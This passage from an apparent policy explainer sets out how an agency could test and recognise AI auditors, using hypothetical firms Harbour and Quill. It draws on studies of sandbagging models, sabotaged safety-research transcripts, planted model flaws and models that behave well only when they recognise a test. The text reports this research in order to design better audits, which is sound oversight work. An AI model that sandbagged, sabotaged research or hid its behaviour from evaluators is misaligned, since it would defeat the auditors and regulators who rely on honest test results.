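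An agency that copied this design would need to use several behaviours and training methods, or an applicant could pass by being good at finding one kind of flaw. It should also allow fewer guesses, since an auditor who accused a developer of ten things and was right about one would not be much use. Applicants could practise on AuditBench because it is public, but the agency would need secret cases for the test. AuditBench's models may also be too easy to audit, because Sheshadri and colleagues point out that flaws instilled by narrow training may leave clearer traces than flaws that arise naturally.

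The most successful tools used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that examined the audited model's internals helped in some cases but did less well overall, so deeper access doesn't automatically lead to better findings.

The test models also need checking. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that success in recovering a planted bias was related to how the model had performed on its builders' validation checks. If the agency gave Quill well-made models and another evaluator badly made ones, any difference in their results could partly reflect the quality of the models.

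Marking is also difficult because an auditor may identify only part of a flaw. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that typically recognised a model's advocacy for animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information. The agency could give half a mark for identifying the subject of a flaw and a full mark for explaining what the model does and when.

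#### Clean cases and false alarms

An auditor who declared every model dangerous would find every planted flaw. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to guard against this. One team prepared two sandbagging models, which concealed their true capabilities when tested, and three innocent ones with odd but harmless habits. Another team had to tell them apart.

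After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it got two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues stress that five models and one auditing team are too few to support statistical guarantees, but the false alarms show why a test needs to include innocent models.

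To win outright, the team had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50% confident that any innocent model was sandbagging. It also had to present legible evidence for each accusation. The agency could use a similar rule, because a developer can respond to an accusation only if it comes with evidence.

Records can be as hard to judge as models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people audited records of AI safety experiments, some of which a researcher had sabotaged. With AI assistance and 90 minutes of working time per record, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases, but also 17 of 49 honest ones. Real audits last much longer, and one researcher carried out all the sabotage, so these rates may not apply to Harbour or Quill.

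False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose auditors with the same accuracy examined 10,000 records, 100 of which were sabotaged. They would flag about 55 sabotaged records and about 3,430 unsabotaged ones, so only 1.6% of their warnings would be correct. Shenoy and colleagues give the same figure. At these rates, a single warning would justify further review but not a fine.

The agency should also check a supposed false alarm before marking it as an error. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove every oddity from the models they started with, so an auditor could have found a real problem that nobody had planted.

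#### How much can a small test prove?

Suppose Harbour finds 32 of 40 faults planted in company records, and Quill finds eight of ten flaws planted in models. Both find 80%, but the evidence for Harbour's rate is much stronger because it comes from four times as many tests.

| Result | Share found | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, faults in records | 32 of 40 | About 64 to 91% |
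| Quill, flaws in models | 8 of 10 | About 44 to 97% |
| Harbour, flaws in models | 1 of 10 | About 0.3 to 45% |

If the standard requires auditors to find at least 60% of serious flaws, Harbour's whole interval for records is above the minimum, but Quill's interval for models extends below it. An auditor with a true rate of 60% would find at least eight of ten flaws about one time in six, but at least 32 of 40 less than one time in 100.

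Ten cases are still enough to reveal a serious lack of skill. An auditor that finds 60% of flaws in models would score as badly as Harbour less than once in 500 tests.

These calculations treat each case as independent. Forty versions of the same flaw would provide much less information than forty different flaws, because an auditor who recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

A large test of model evaluation would also take a lot of staff time. If each model took two people three days, 40 flawed models would take 240 person-days, or more than three weeks' work for everyone at Quill. Adding an equal number of clean models would double this. The agency can spread out the work by starting with ten flawed models and adding new ones each year.

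Testing only a few clean models also leaves the auditor's false-alarm rate uncertain. If Quill wrongly flags one of ten, its actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that frontier models can behave differently under evaluation. The agency should therefore ask each applicant how it would detect this, and test applicants on some models that misbehave only when an evaluation looks like ordinary use.

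Training a model on a single correct answer restored full performance in all of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that the model was sandbagging. An auditor needs the developer's permission to train the model, so a weak result may reflect restricted access as much as the auditor's lack of skill.

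### Step 7: Decide

Officials who did not carry out the assessment make the decision and publish their reasons. The agency recognises Harbour for procedures only. In a full audit, Harbour may state moderate assurance for its conclusions about procedures, but a recognised evaluator must test the models. Brundage and colleagues support partnerships between large firms and specialists, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. If Harbour takes the lead, it needs someone who can question the specialist's work, or it will copy the specialist's figures as it once copied the developer's.

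Harbour could eventually build its own testing team. BSI, a real certifier, introduced an assessment of applications built on large language models in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. It can measure accuracy, toxicity and the quality of summaries, among other things. A certifier could reasonably start there, but offering a similar assessment would not qualify Harbour to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

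Quill receives conditional recognition for testing models. Before it starts a recognised audit, it must bar anyone who owns shares in a company from leading that company's audit, record why findings change after a developer comments, and have a second person check every test environment. Recognition is provisional until Quill has examined 30 more flawed models and a similar number of clean ones, and it lapses after two years if the results are not good enough. Quill's score of six on procedures just meets the requirement, but the review of its files raised doubts, so the agency leaves that part of the application open until Quill has taken the records test.

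The agency treats the two applicants differently because Quill can rewrite its rules in a few weeks, whereas Harbour would need years to learn how to test models. But new rules may not change Quill's habits, so the agency will have a second team repeat part of one of Quill's first audits.

### Step 8: Monitor, and reassess when something changes

The agency gives both applicants fresh proficiency cases every year and has a second team recheck a random sample of their audits. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, combining the best answers from two human audits raised the average score for identifying sabotage from 21.9% to 33.9%. Achieving that gain depends on knowing which answers are right, which is easier in a test than in a real audit.

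An annual check would be too slow for some changes, so the agency also lists events that require an earlier reassessment.

| Event | What the agency examines |
|---|---|
| A second team finds a serious fault that the auditor missed | Other recent audits, then a new proficiency test |
| A developer has a serious incident after a favourable audit | Whether the audit covered the cause and the evidence supported the conclusion |
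| A test environment exposes data or reaches real systems | Security, and every run that used the same configuration |
| Key specialists leave | Competence in their field |
| The auditor gains a new owner, major client or business tie | Independence |
| Developers release a new kind of model, or models begin to recognise the auditor's tests | Whether its methods still work |
| The auditor changes the AI tools it relies on | Detection and false-alarm rates with the new tools |
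| Somebody leaks the proficiency cases | Results that may reflect prior knowledge |
| The reference standard changes | The whole scheme, clause by clause |

AI tools belong on the list because they can change an auditor's performance quickly. The best AI models in Shenoy and colleagues' study probably identified more sabotage than the human auditors, though the uncertainty was large. If Quill replaced its main tool, last year's test results might no longer reflect its performance.

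A change in the developer's model may invalidate Quill's findings about that model, but it does not invalidate Quill's recognition unless Quill's methods no longer work on the new version. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review of a finding.

*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier scheme for certifying AI systems, in which Malta's technology regulator, the MDIA, approved auditors based on the combined expertise of their specialists. The MDIA required a follow-up audit after every material change to a system and at renewal every two years. Auditing every change would be much harder for frontier systems that developers update every few days. An agency could instead require an immediate review when a developer removes a safeguard or releases a much more capable model, and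 leave smaller changes to automated monitoring.

### Step 9: Withdraw recognition

Food safety offers a precedent for withdrawing an auditor's recognition. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of foodborne illness, or if the auditor refuses to show its records to the agency.

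Refusing to hand over records is a good reason to suspend an AI auditor at once, because the agency needs those records to supervise the auditor's work. An incident at an audited developer should lead to an investigation before any decision to withdraw recognition. Even an auditor that finds 80% of serious flaws misses one in five, so a single miss doesn't prove that the audit was poor. Automatic withdrawal would also encourage auditors to raise false alarms or avoid the riskiest developers.

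Suppose that a year after the decision, Quill discovers that one of its test environments was open to the internet for nine days, and waits six weeks to tell its clients. No model reached a real system and Quill's test results remain excellent, but the agency suspends Quill because prompt notice was an essential requirement. Quill has to identify every affected run, and may resume after an outside specialist has checked its environments. Meanwhile, Harbour has started selling biological safety tests without a recognised partner. The agency orders Harbour to stop selling them, tells the clients that bought them not to rely on them, and lets Harbour continue its audits of procedures.

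Quill's suspension leaves its clients without an evaluator. As with notified bodies, the agency would hesitate to suspend the only one available, so it should recognise at least two for each risk before the law requires developers to use one.
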